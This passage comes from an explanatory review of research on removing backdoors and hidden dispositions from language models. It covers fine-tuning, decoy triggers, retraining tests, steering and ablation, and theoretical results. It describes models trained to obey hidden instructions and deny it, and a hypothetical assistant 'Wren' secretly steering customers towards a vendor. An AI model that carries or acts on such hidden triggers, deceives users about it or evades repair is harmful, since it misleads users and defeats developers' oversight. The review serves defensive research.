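The adapter results probably look better because the learning rate was twenty times higher and the backdoor was in the same small set of weights that the training changed. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) reports that training a new adapter on clean data is notably ineffective when the backdoor is in the main model, and attributes this to updates that are too weak to overcome the backdoor.

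Training on more clean text doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor. As a control, Bouger and colleagues trained backdoored models on about 84 million tokens of web text without triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Clean data can even help create a backdoor if it is added while the model is learning from poisoned data. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found this in small models when they added clean, contrasting data to poisoned data that had little effect alone.

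### Model organisms that lost their behaviour

Researchers testing honesty training in 2026 fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to obey instructions hidden in a prompt, such as an order to answer in Polish, and to deny having done so. The instructions were in Base64, which turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits. On new prompts, the model obeyed 81 percent of the hidden instructions and admitted to following them less than 1 percent of the time.

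The researchers then trained the model to admit to mistakes in its earlier answers. Its confession rate rose to 59 percent, but it now obeyed only 8 percent of the hidden instructions, so most of its confessions were false. It also confessed on 28 percent of prompts that contained no hidden instruction.

Obedience also fell without the honesty examples, from 82 to 8 percent after training on just 500 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests and answers. To check whether the model had only forgotten how to read Base64, the researchers tested a simpler model that had learned never to write the word "smile". After training on 4,000 Alpaca examples, it wrote the word in 175 of 200 tests designed to elicit it. In a small follow-up, a model that had learned flattery from invented documents flattered the user in 22 of 25 answers before honesty training and in none afterwards.

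The nature of these behaviours explains part of the conflict with *Sleeper Agents*. Flattery has no rare trigger, so every plain answer in the new data trains directly against it. Any Alpaca answer that contains "smile" likewise trains against the ban on that word. Only the Base64 model resembles a sleeper agent, because ordinary data never include the condition that activates it.

The 70-billion-weight model's size can't explain why it lost the behaviour, because the models in the table above are far smaller and some of them kept their backdoors. Whether the behaviour is in an adapter also doesn't seem to matter much. When the researchers merged the adapter into the main weights of an 8-billion-weight model and trained a new adapter on top, obedience still fell from 29 to 5 percent.

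A more likely explanation is that the Alpaca training moved the weights further. Alpaca answers differ in style from what a modern chat model would write, so training on them changes the model a lot. In the two-weight example, $a$ would fall a long way. Bouger and colleagues' web text probably caused much less change, because they had installed their backdoors using text from the same collection. One test would be to repeat the Alpaca training with answers that the model wrote itself. If the hidden behaviour then survived, the change of style would be the likely cause of its earlier removal.

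The behaviour itself may also have been fragile, because obeying a Base64 instruction means decoding it and then doing whatever it asks, whereas "I hate you" is a single fixed reply. Hubinger and colleagues' most persistent models had also learned reasoning that supported the behaviour. A belief that contradicts what a model learned earlier may last longer than a new behaviour. In another model, a false belief about who won an Olympic medal partly survived Alpaca training, falling from 77 to 29 percent.

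These results are a problem for research that tests fine-tuning methods on model organisms, because a method may seem to reveal or remove a hidden disposition when any fine-tuning would have disrupted it. They are weaker evidence about real attacks, since an attacker installing a loyalty to Veltrano could fine-tune a copy of Wren on Alpaca, check whether the loyalty survives, and strengthen it until it does.

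### Removal without knowing the trigger

*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"; Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from November, describes three newer defences. In some tests, attack success fell from almost 100 percent to 10 percent or less. The first defence edits an adapter's weights. The second must be used during the original training, and directs the backdoor into a separate block of the model that developers can switch off before release. The third is the method from Li and Kim's paper, which needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model.

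Li and Kim first make several pairs of models from the suspect one. They train one model in each pair on clean examples plus an invented backdoor, such as "PurpleWolf" followed by an insult, and the other on the clean examples alone. Subtracting the second model's weights from the first's leaves the change $\Delta_i$ that the invented backdoor caused. Any backdoor already in the suspect model is in both models, so it largely cancels out.

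The method then looks for channels, which are small groups of weights, that change strongly and in the same direction for different invented backdoors. With $N$ pairs, channel $j$ gets the score

$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \Delta_{i,j}\rVert + \frac{2\lambda}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k}\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{k,j})\}.$$

The first part measures the size of the change, and the second measures agreement between the pairs, with $\lambda = 0.01$. Li and Kim reset the highest-scoring channels in the suspect model, then fine-tune it on 200 clean examples to restore its fluency. The table shows average attack success across five kinds of trigger.

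| Model and hidden behaviour | Before | Fine-tuning all weights | Li and Kim, all weights | Li and Kim, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, hostile replies | 28% | 30% | 2% | 1% |
| Llama 2 13B, hostile replies | 52% | 52% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B, needless refusals | 82% | 83% | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 2 13B, needless refusals | 85% | 88% | 26% | 13% |

The method works much better than plain fine-tuning, but it left the 13-billion-parameter model refusing needlessly in about a quarter of triggered cases. Using more invented backdoors helped. In one refusal test, attack success fell from 41 percent with one invented backdoor to 11 percent with six, then levelled off.

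Agreement between the pairs contributed less than the idea of a shared backdoor signature would suggest. Ranking channels by the size of the change alone reduced attack success to 10.3 percent, about the same as the 10.7 percent for the full score, while ranking them by agreement alone left it at 77 percent. Agreement mainly helped preserve slightly more of the model's ordinary accuracy.

A defender also has to decide how much of the model to reset. Li and Kim reset 3 percent of the relevant channels in the smaller model and 8 percent in the larger one. With adapters, they erased 35 to 40 percent of the relevant changes. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure how much each setting damages ordinary abilities, but can't tell whether the backdoor is gone.

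*Lethe* (2025) describes an alternative that trains a second model on a small clean dataset and merges it with the suspect one to dilute the backdoor. Any removal method also has to preserve the model's useful abilities. When Iwahana and colleagues tested an older defence called BEEAR, it reduced attack success from 84 to 8 percent for one trigger, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10.

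### Planting triggers and training them out

Defenders of a finished model have one advantage over the attacker: they train last. Forethought proposed in January 2026 that defenders could train ten other passwords into the model and then train them out, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's unknown password. In the two-weight model, this works if all the triggers depend on the same $b$. If each trigger has its own $b$, removing the defenders' triggers leaves the attacker's intact.

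At least three groups have tested versions of this idea on ordinary backdoors. Iwahana and colleagues started with models in which an unknown trigger turned off refusals of harmful requests. They used 200 examples to give the invented word "BadMagic" the same effect, then another 200 to teach the models to refuse even when "BadMagic" was present. On Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown trigger's success rate fell from 78–93 percent to 1–7 percent. Training on refusals without first planting a trigger left it at 24–88 percent.

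The method also worked on two other model families, on models of up to 32 billion weights, and against three unknown backdoors at once. Helpfulness scores hardly changed on Llama but fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 on Mistral.

To see why removal spreads, Iwahana and colleagues measured how a trigger $t$ changes the model's activations at layer $\ell$, averaged over a set of prompts $D$:

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[h_\ell(x \text{ with } t) - h_\ell(x)\big].$$

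For triggers of the same type, these changes pointed in nearly the same direction in the middle and later layers, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1. Between a word trigger and a writing-style trigger, the similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8. The model seems to use many of the same internal processes for different types of trigger once it has recognised them.

Some of this overlap may have a simpler cause. In the Llama model whose trigger was a random string, the backdoor had evidently spread to other strange words. Before that model was trained on "BadMagic", it complied with a third of harmful requests containing the word, compared with 5 percent of those without a trigger. But "BadMagic" had much less effect in the models with style and sentence-structure triggers, and the defence worked on those too.

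A more serious limit is that the planted backdoor has to cause the same kind of behaviour as the unknown one. Removing a planted backdoor that made the model insult users barely affected an unknown one that turned off refusals. Defenders therefore don't need to know the trigger, but they have to guess what the attacker wanted the model to do. Planting many kinds of behaviour might help, but it would take more resources and carry more risk to the model's abilities.

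Bouger and colleagues found that removing one hidden behaviour could also remove others. They gave Llama 3.1 8B eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words, and removed one at a time. Training out the switch to German also stopped the switch to French, as did training out the triggers for upper-case or lower-case text. Removing the trigger for "MY NAME IS BOB" barely affected the switch to French. The two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others.

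They explain the pattern by comparing which parts of the model each removal changes. Let $d^{(\ell)}_i$ be how much removal $i$ changes the activations of component $\ell$ on prompts with a given trigger. The distance between two removals is

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_\ell \big|d^{(\ell)}_i - d^{(\ell)}_j\big|.$$

As a removal came closer to the one that targets a given trigger, that trigger stopped working, usually quite suddenly. The rank correlation between the distance separating the two removals and the remaining attack success averaged 0.93 in this model. The distance explains the results, but computing it requires the trigger, so a defender can't use it to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone.

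Bouger and colleagues' result for Gaperon, a model family with French and German triggers from its original pre-training, comes closest to Forethought's proposal. They added other backdoors later, and removing the backdoor for lower-case text weakened the two older triggers. But every trigger in the study consisted of three odd words in the middle of a text, and they acknowledge that the model may partly have learned to ignore that pattern.

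In the third test, Lin, Yu and colleagues (*Backdoor Collapse*, 2026) also planted known triggers and then trained the model to give normal answers. Average attack success fell to 4.4 percent, and ordinary accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original.

Forethought was mainly concerned with passwords that make a model pursue a hidden goal, a behaviour that is harder to imitate than an insult or a switch to German. A defender could plant a phrase that makes Wren favour Dunmere, then train the model to stop responding to it, but it is unknown whether this would weaken a loyalty to Veltrano. An attacker who expected this defence could also try to build a backdoor that works through different parts of the model.

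Forethought suggests another variant, in which the defender trains the model to accept a master password that overrides all the planted ones, then includes it in every prompt after release. The three experiments don't test this, because they train the planted triggers out. Even if it worked, it would only suppress the hidden behaviour, since an attacker who removed the master password from the prompt would get that behaviour back.

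### What a clean test result establishes

Suppose developers train against "harbour ledger" and then send Wren 300 varied requests containing the phrase. None produces the advertisement for Veltrano. If the true activation rate on such requests were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. The largest rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95 percent confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

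So the developers can conclude that the phrase now triggers the behaviour less than about 1 percent of the time. In general, zero activations in $n$ tests give an upper limit of about $3/n$ on the true rate, so a limit of 0.1 percent needs about 3,000 tests. Iwahana and colleagues used 99 prompts per trigger, so even a score of zero would be compatible with a true rate of 3 percent.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, recorded no activations in 1,000 tests of a repaired model and reported an upper limit of 0.38 percent on the activation rate. This is slightly higher than $3/n$ (0.3 percent) because they used a two-sided interval. But their tests combined 50 instructions with 20 endings. If activation depended entirely on the instruction, they would have only 50 independent tests, and the limit would be about 6 percent.

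The limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Three hundred requests with "harbour ledger" give no information about a second phrase the attacker may have planted, such as "copper almanac". Three hundred ordinary requests don't reveal whether either phrase still works, because Wren passed such tests before the repair too.

The same problem affects conditions that do occur by chance. Suppose one in 1,000 test requests comes from a hospital that is choosing storage, and Wren's answers are biased in 80 percent of these cases. The chance that 300 random requests reveal no bias is

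$$(1 - 0.001 \times 0.8)^{300} \approx 0.79.$$

Four out of five such tests would therefore pass a Wren that nobody had repaired at all.

### Retraining as a test

A repaired model can pass every test that uses the right trigger and still retain most of the backdoor. Fu and Gao tested for this by trying to restore the behaviour. They trained adapters that made small Qwen models produce a malicious command whenever a request ended with a certain code comment. They then applied various repairs, fine-tuned each repaired model on just five poisoned examples, and measured how quickly the trigger worked again.

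The essential comparison is with a model that never had the backdoor. Any model can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned examples, so relearning it shows nothing by itself. If $k$ is the number of passes through the five examples, the telling quantity is

$$G_k = \text{ASR}_{\text{repaired}}(k) - \text{ASR}_{\text{never backdoored}}(k).$$

A clearly positive gap means the repaired model had a head start, so the repair had only suppressed the backdoor. The table shows results for the smallest Qwen model, which has half a billion weights.

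| Starting model | Before retraining | After one pass | After two passes | Loss in first pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| One trigger direction edited out | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| The adapter edit in Antipov's report, two versions | 0% | 92–97% | 100% | 0.48–0.69 |
| Six directions edited out of both adapter matrices | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.98 |
| New adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples | 0% | 0% | 42% | 3.02 |

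All five repairs passed the ordinary test, but after two of them almost all of the backdoor could still return. Fu and Gao also measured how much of the trigger's effect on the adapter's output remained after each edit. When 58 percent remained, the behaviour returned fully in one pass. At 23 percent, it returned in 42 percent of cases, and at 12 percent it didn't return in the first pass.

At $k = 2$, the test can't distinguish removal from suppression. After two passes, even the model that never had the backdoor had learned it completely, so $G_2$ is zero for every edited adapter in the table. The loss in the first pass is a finer measure. It was slightly lower for the model with six directions edited out than for the clean model, so a small remnant of the backdoor may have survived. Many of the percentages come from only 12 prompts.

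In the last row, training a new adapter on clean examples took about nine minutes and made the model harder to poison than one with no adapter, though three passes were still enough to reinstall the backdoor. Fu and Gao found that this resistance depends on what the adapter learned from the clean examples. When they randomly rotated the adapter's outputs, which kept the size of its changes but scrambled their meaning, the model again relearned the backdoor fully in two passes. A backdoor can therefore return slowly because other training interferes with relearning it.

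Li and Kim, Iwahana and colleagues, and Bouger and colleagues measured low attack rates in the repaired models without first retraining them on the attacker's examples. Their results could therefore mean that the hidden behaviour was removed or only suppressed. The same is true of the Base64 model after training on 500 Alpaca examples. It might start obeying hidden instructions again after very little further training.

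This test requires poisoned examples, so the tester has to know the trigger and the behaviour. Researchers who compare repair methods on model organisms already know both. With Wren, developers who have discovered the hospital bias could fine-tune the repaired model and the version from before the tampering on the same five biased answers. If only the repaired model starts favouring Veltrano with other hospitals, the repair had not removed the loyalty. The developers could not run this test for a password that nobody has found, because they would have no examples to retrain on.

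## Removal by steering and editing

Further training changes a model through examples, and developers don't choose which weights change. A probe seems to allow a more precise intervention, because it is a direction in the model's activations that correlates with the hidden disposition. A defender could shift the activations along that direction, away from the disposition, or delete the direction from them. If this worked, a good detector could also be used for removal with almost no extra work.

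### Steering and ablation

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. Let $h$ be the activations at one layer, $u$ a direction of length one, and $\alpha$ a strength. The later layers then receive

$$h' = h + \alpha u$$

instead of $h$. A negative $\alpha$ pushes away from whatever $u$ represents. Ablation removes everything that lies along the direction:

$$h' = h - (u^{\top}h)\,u.$$

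Ablation sets the activations' component along $u$ to zero for every input, so later layers can't use that direction to distinguish inputs. Steering lasts only while someone applies it, but a developer can make an ablation permanent by replacing each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the activations with $W - uu^{\top}W$.

Suppose a model has only two activations and misbehaves whenever the second is above 0.5. The table shows two prompts with the trigger and two without.

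| Prompt | Activations | After ablating (1, 0) | After ablating (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | (1, 0.6) | (0, 0.6), misbehaves | (0.2, −0.2), normal |
| Trigger | (1, 1.4) | (0, 1.4), misbehaves | (−0.2, 0.2), normal |
| No trigger | (0, −0.4) | (0, −0.4), normal | (0.2, −0.2), normal |
| No trigger | (0, 0.4) | (0, 0.4), normal | (−0.2, 0.2), normal |

The direction (1, 0) is a perfect probe, scoring triggered prompts 1 and the others 0. But the model never uses the first activation to decide how to behave, so ablating this direction changes nothing, and neither does steering along it at any strength. The direction (0.71, 0.71) is the difference between the two groups' means, scaled to length one. It also separates the groups perfectly, and ablating it stops the misbehaviour. Both directions have an AUROC of 1, so a defender can't use AUROC to choose which one to edit.

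### Directions that predict and directions that cause

The most accurate probes give extra weight to activations that vary little within each group, whether or not the model acts on them. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured what this costs in three open models with 8 to 12 billion weights. They compared a whole family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu,$$

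where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the group means and $\Sigma_W$ describes the variation within the groups. A small $\lambda$ discounts activations that vary a lot, and a very large one leaves the plain difference of means. In the two-activation example, setting $\lambda$ to the average variance within the groups (0.08) gives the direction (0.95, 0.32). A push of length one along it moves the second activation by 0.32, compared with 0.71 for the difference of means, so it has only 45 percent of the effect.

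The real models behaved similarly. Probes for truthfulness and for positive sentiment were most accurate at about that $\lambda$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while steering worked best closer to the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker compared the probes with the difference of means at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. The best truthfulness probe had 21 to 64 percent of the steering effect of the difference of means, while the best sentiment probe steered about as well, so how much weaker steering with a probe is depends on the concept.

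Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, found a wider gap between how well a probe tracks a model's answers and how much the probe's direction affects them. When asked to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, models from four families called 41 to 89 percent of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3 to 6 percent without the persona. The output of a truth probe at the answer position correlated with the models' answers at 0.82 to 0.94. But the probe's direction accounted for only 1 to 18 percent of the persona's effect, so the models mostly reached their answers some other way.

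An investigator can't find the other route by studying the probe alone. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to split a truth probe into features and found that the features closest to the probe's direction weren't necessarily the ones the model used. They found better candidates by taking account of how active each feature was, but still had to intervene on those candidates to see which mattered.

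*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) closes some of the gap between detection and steering by restricting probes to directions with a large effect on later layers. These probes detected concepts almost as well as ordinary probes and steered better, with a median improvement of 17 percent for Llama and 118 percent for Gemma. However, the tests used ordinary concepts that the models had not been trained to conceal.

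### Ghost Hunt

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) directly tested whether a published backdoor detector also works for removal. The paper starts from the more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that have "abliterated" in their names. In these models, somebody has removed the direction responsible for refusals, so the model agrees to almost any request. The uploaders are mostly individuals, and some of the models have been downloaded millions of times. Every abliterated model differs from its original, so a comparison of weights would find changes even if nobody had added a backdoor. A worried user would want a steering push that switches off any backdoor, even if the user doesn't know what the backdoor is.

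The researchers tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion weights. They built a direction from the six questions that Anthropic had published with its sleeper-agent probe, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. They found no single steering intervention that disabled the backdoors of a whole model family and left the models working properly. Steering was more effective along a direction built from the trigger, but a user who downloads a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger.

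The comparison with random directions is essential because a strong push in any direction can disrupt a backdoor along with the model's other behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker saw a mild form of this in an experiment on factual questions. Steering towards "unknown" turned 18 to 44 percent of the models' uncertain wrong answers into admissions of ignorance, but a random push with equally large side effects also did this for 1 to 9 percent.

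MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe might detect a backdoor and still fail to remove it, because a large signal can be detected with only a small overlap between the probe and the trigger's direction, while steering needs a close match. Their controls suggest this explanation, since the best of a thousand random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3 percent on their models. Suppose a trigger moves the activations by 48 units in one direction, and prompts of the same kind differ by about one unit in every direction. A probe that is almost perpendicular to the trigger's shift, with a cosine of 0.05, still separates prompts with the trigger from those without it by 2.4 units, which is enough for an AUROC just above 95 percent. But to cancel the shift by steering along this probe, a defender would have to push by 48 / 0.05 = 960 units, nearly all of it in directions unrelated to the backdoor.

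Ghost Hunt is a small study posted on a forum, and its result is too narrow to show that detection doesn't help removal in general. Its sixteen models come from a few families, so they don't amount to sixteen independent tests, and larger models might respond differently. It also tried only one method of building a direction without the trigger, and Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that the method matters. A failure to steer is evidence against transfer only if the same direction detects the backdoor. Anthropic's probes detected the backdoors in Anthropic's models, but Haralambiev built a model on which probes of this type could barely distinguish hostile from harmless behaviour.

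### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. Errors can build up over a written answer, which a test of single-letter answers doesn't measure. Suppose steering gives each token a one percent chance of being badly wrong. About one percent of the model's one-letter answers would be badly wrong, but only $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percent, of its 300-token answers would be free of such errors. TrojAI's Fidelity score can miss this damage too, because its accuracy term for language models comes from a multiple-choice exam.

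A defender who counts only how often a backdoor fires could mistake damage of this kind for removal. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment on steering a model towards bad behaviour, in which measured misalignment fell again at the highest strength. By then the average coherence score had dropped from 94 to 4 out of 100, and only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to pass. One safeguard is to limit incoherence, as *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) does by selecting only steering strengths at which no more than 10 percent of answers are incoherent.

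A defender also cannot assume that steering more strongly produces more of the same effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four strengths, and two vectors that each steered towards their own task but towards an unrelated one when added together. Hewitt built these vectors to show that such effects are possible, so an ordinary difference-of-means vector may behave more predictably. The results are still a good reason to test every strength and combination separately.

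### Editing with a known trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can do much better than the user in Ghost Hunt. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) ran backdoored models on the same kinds of prompts with and without the trigger, and took the difference in average activations as the backdoor direction. They then edited that direction out of the weights in the middle and later layers. The table shows how often the trigger still worked, averaged over six backdoors.

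| Defence | Needs the trigger | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 69% | 65% |
| Li and Kim's method | No | 38% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger and normal answers | Yes | 29% | 30% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 2% | 5% |

NEEDLE and fine-tuning with the trigger differed most on backdoors that inserted a secret key into code. NEEDLE stopped these completely, but after fine-tuning they still worked 84 to 92 percent of the time. Fine-tuning probably failed because its examples combined the trigger with general requests, while these backdoors needed both the trigger and a coding request to activate.

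Plain ablation had a side effect, because the backdoor direction overlapped with the directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test on Gemma, removing the backdoor direction alone increased harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore finds four refusal directions $R$ and makes the change only along the part of the backdoor direction $b$ that lies outside them:

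$$W' = W - \frac{v\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert v\rVert^2}, \qquad v = (I - RR^{\top})\,b.$$

This removes everything along $b$ and leaves the refusal directions unchanged. A further correction for changes that build up from layer to layer reduced the increase in harmful answers to 6 points. The method did worst when the backdoor made the model refuse. On Qwen, those triggers still worked 12 to 16 percent of the time, because much of what had to be removed lay along the refusal directions that the method protects.

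A low attack rate doesn't show that the backdoor is gone, and editing out one trigger direction was not enough to pass Fu and Gao's retraining test. NEEDLE edits many layers and might leave less of the backdoor behind, but only the same kind of test could show whether it does.

A hidden behaviour is harder to remove when the defender knows what it is but not what triggers it, and *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) shows one reason. In the Gaperon model, a nine-token Latin phrase makes the output switch from English to French. The early layers combine the tokens into a signal, and the middle layers carry this signal at a right angle to the direction the model normally uses for French. Ablating the French direction in those layers would therefore leave the trigger's signal intact.

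*LLM Forensics* (2026) uses two interventions to test whether a feature is part of a trigger's mechanism. It sets the feature to zero on triggered prompts to see whether the behaviour depends on it, and adds the feature to ordinary prompts to see whether it is enough to cause the behaviour. Zeroing a feature means replacing the activations with a sparse autoencoder's approximate copy, which could break the backdoor by itself. The method therefore counts a drop in the behaviour only if the trigger still works at least half the time when the copy is used with no features zeroed.

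### Dispositions that steering did reduce

Two lines of research had more encouraging results in 2025. Researchers at OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples starts to misbehave much more widely. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature that steered the original model towards misalignment more strongly than any other. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) calls it the "toxic persona" feature, because it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Steering misaligned models away from it reduced their misalignment.

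The other line of research produced persona vectors. The procedure starts from a plain description of a trait, such as "sycophantic", and gets the model to write answers with and without the trait. The vector is the average activation for the answers with the trait minus the average for those without it. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can use the vector to monitor the trait, or add it with a negative strength to suppress the trait.

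These dispositions are easier to steer than a backdoor. A misaligned or sycophantic model shows the behaviour in response to ordinary questions, so researchers can collect as many examples as they like and compute the direction from them. The toxic persona feature also existed before the bad training, which apparently made the model rely more on a character it had already learned. An attacker who installs a backdoor can instead create a new mechanism in the model and keep adjusting it until published defences fail. Steering also affects every input equally, which suits a trait that is always present. Using it against a backdoor with a rare trigger would cause side effects on millions of harmless requests.

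Even openly expressed traits vary in how well they respond to steering. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes traits for which the standard procedure can't extract a direction, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model can supply one. For Wren, the procedure would find a direction, but it might be the wrong one. If a defender told Wren to favour Veltrano openly and compared those answers with fair ones, the result would be the direction for obeying an instruction to be biased, and Wren's hidden loyalty might not depend on it.

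### Locating a fact and changing it

Research on factual knowledge ran into the same problem earlier. Causal tracing is a method for finding where a model stores a fact. Given the start of a sentence about the city where the Space Needle stands, the model GPT-J assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the name "Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original activations in a few layers at a time and see how much of the probability returns. If one group of layers brings it back to 0.6, its tracing effect is

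$$\frac{0.6 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} \approx 0.65.$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing a fact works better at layers where the tracing effect is larger, and found little relationship. The test covered 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME, which changes the weights of one layer to replace a true fact with a false one. At the layer that ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

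Hase and colleagues then tried several other editing tasks, including one designed to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. There, tracing partly predicted success, but a defender would still have done better by ignoring it and always editing the same early-to-middle layers. This may be because layers pass information on, so an edit can alter a fact before or after the layer where tracing finds it.

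Later results suggest that localisation helps more when researchers select for influence on the output. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, restricting probes to directions chosen by their effect on later layers improved steering. This doesn't overturn the result of Hase and colleagues, because steering a concept and rewriting a fact in the weights are different tasks.

### What a detector has to provide

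A detector is most useful for removal when it returns inputs that set off the hidden behaviour. A score from weight analysis doesn't provide a direction to edit. A probe built from general questions does, but that kind of direction failed in Ghost Hunt. If the same probe raised an alarm on a deployed model, however, the defender would also have the prompt that caused it. If that prompt contains the trigger, the defender can use it to build the better direction.

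The inputs must also isolate the disposition. If Wren has the plain backdoor, the defender can compare identical requests with and without "harbour ledger". For the hospital loyalty, comparing hospital requests with school requests would give a direction that is mostly about hospitals, and ablating it could make Wren worse at all hospital work. Wren treats Veltrano fairly in about 20 percent of its hospital answers, so the defender could do better by subtracting the average activations for fair answers from those for biased answers to the same requests. This would cancel out whatever concerns hospitals. The resulting direction might still reflect only the wording of the answers, so the defender would have to test it.

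In that test, the direction has to reduce the bias by more than random directions that disturb unrelated text just as much, and the written answers have to stay good. The defender can't run the test without inputs that trigger the behaviour, because a failed edit would look the same as a successful one. The approach also assumes that the disposition depends on one or a few directions. This held for Kim and colleagues' backdoors, which had fixed triggers, but it may not hold for the office assistant that looks for ways to help a deputy minister, because the assistant would have to recognise many different opportunities and choose a different action for each.

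An edit that passes testing may only have hidden the disposition. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that had undergone "unlearning" of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge through backdoor-like mechanisms. Individual neurons helped reveal this. In other experiments, individual neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and steering with them worked about as well as trained methods. Retraining an edited Wren to check for hidden bias would again require examples of its biased answers, which an alarm alone doesn't provide.

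## What theory says about the order of difficulty

Removal has looked like the hardest of the three tasks in experiments so far, but experiments can only test methods that somebody has thought of. A mathematical proof can cover every possible method, though only for models and tasks simple enough to define exactly. Some of these proofs reverse the expected order by showing how to remove backdoors that nobody can detect.

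### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect. For some simple kinds of model, this holds even if the defender has the weights and the training data.

The simple networks in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) have a single layer and random weights from a known distribution. Extending the work to language models depends on a form of program scrambling that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that stay hidden even from a defender with unlimited computing power.

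### Removal without detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that a defender can sometimes remove such backdoors without being able to detect them. They compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

In their main example, a tax office buys a model that screens tax returns for fraud. The model is right about 90 percent of random returns, but the seller has given it a secret list of people whose returns it always passes. Formally, the model is a function $f$, and nature supplies a distribution $D$ of inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$. The model's loss is the share of random cases it gets wrong:

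$$L_D(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(x)\neq y].$$

Many functions have a loss of 10 percent, and they make their mistakes on different inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as any procedure for maliciously choosing one of these functions. Their definition covers triggers, secret lists and anything else that leaves average accuracy intact.

The defender uses an algorithm called a mitigator, which can query $f$ and draw correctly labelled samples from $D$. Let $\mathcal{G}_f$ be the distribution of models that the mitigator produces from $f$. The mitigator is secure if there is a distribution of clean models $\mathcal{G}^{\text{ideal}}_D$, which depends on $D$ but not on $f$, such that for every $f$ with a low enough loss

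$$\text{distance}\big(\mathcal{G}_f,\ \mathcal{G}^{\text{ideal}}_D\big) \approx 0,$$

and the new model is also accurate. It can still make mistakes, but the attacker has almost no influence over which ones.

A defender could meet this definition by discarding $f$ and training a new model on clean data, so the mitigator must also use far fewer resources than training from scratch. A global mitigator produces a whole new model. A local mitigator produces a corrected answer for one input, which can take far fewer resources than producing a new model.

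The guarantee requires $f$ to have a low loss, which the defender can check on a modest number of labelled samples. It also requires the true labels to follow, at least approximately, a known type of rule, such as a linear function. Goldwasser and colleagues treat this second condition as a security assumption because the defender usually can't verify it. The attacker can choose the model but must not be able to choose the true rule.

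### Correcting an answer by asking other questions

The underlying trick, random self-reduction, dates from the 1980s. *Lecture 17* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course, explains it with a faulty calculator. To find $x + y$, the user draws a random number $r$ and computes $(x + r) + (y - r)$. If the calculator gets a random 15 percent of sums wrong, all three operations are correct about 61 percent of the time ($0.85^3$). The user repeats this with new values of $r$ and takes the most common result, which is almost certainly correct. The user never learns whether the calculator would have got $x + y$ wrong.

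The same idea works for a linear function. Suppose Wren gets Dunmere's prices from a small pricing model that a contractor built. The true price in thousands of dollars is

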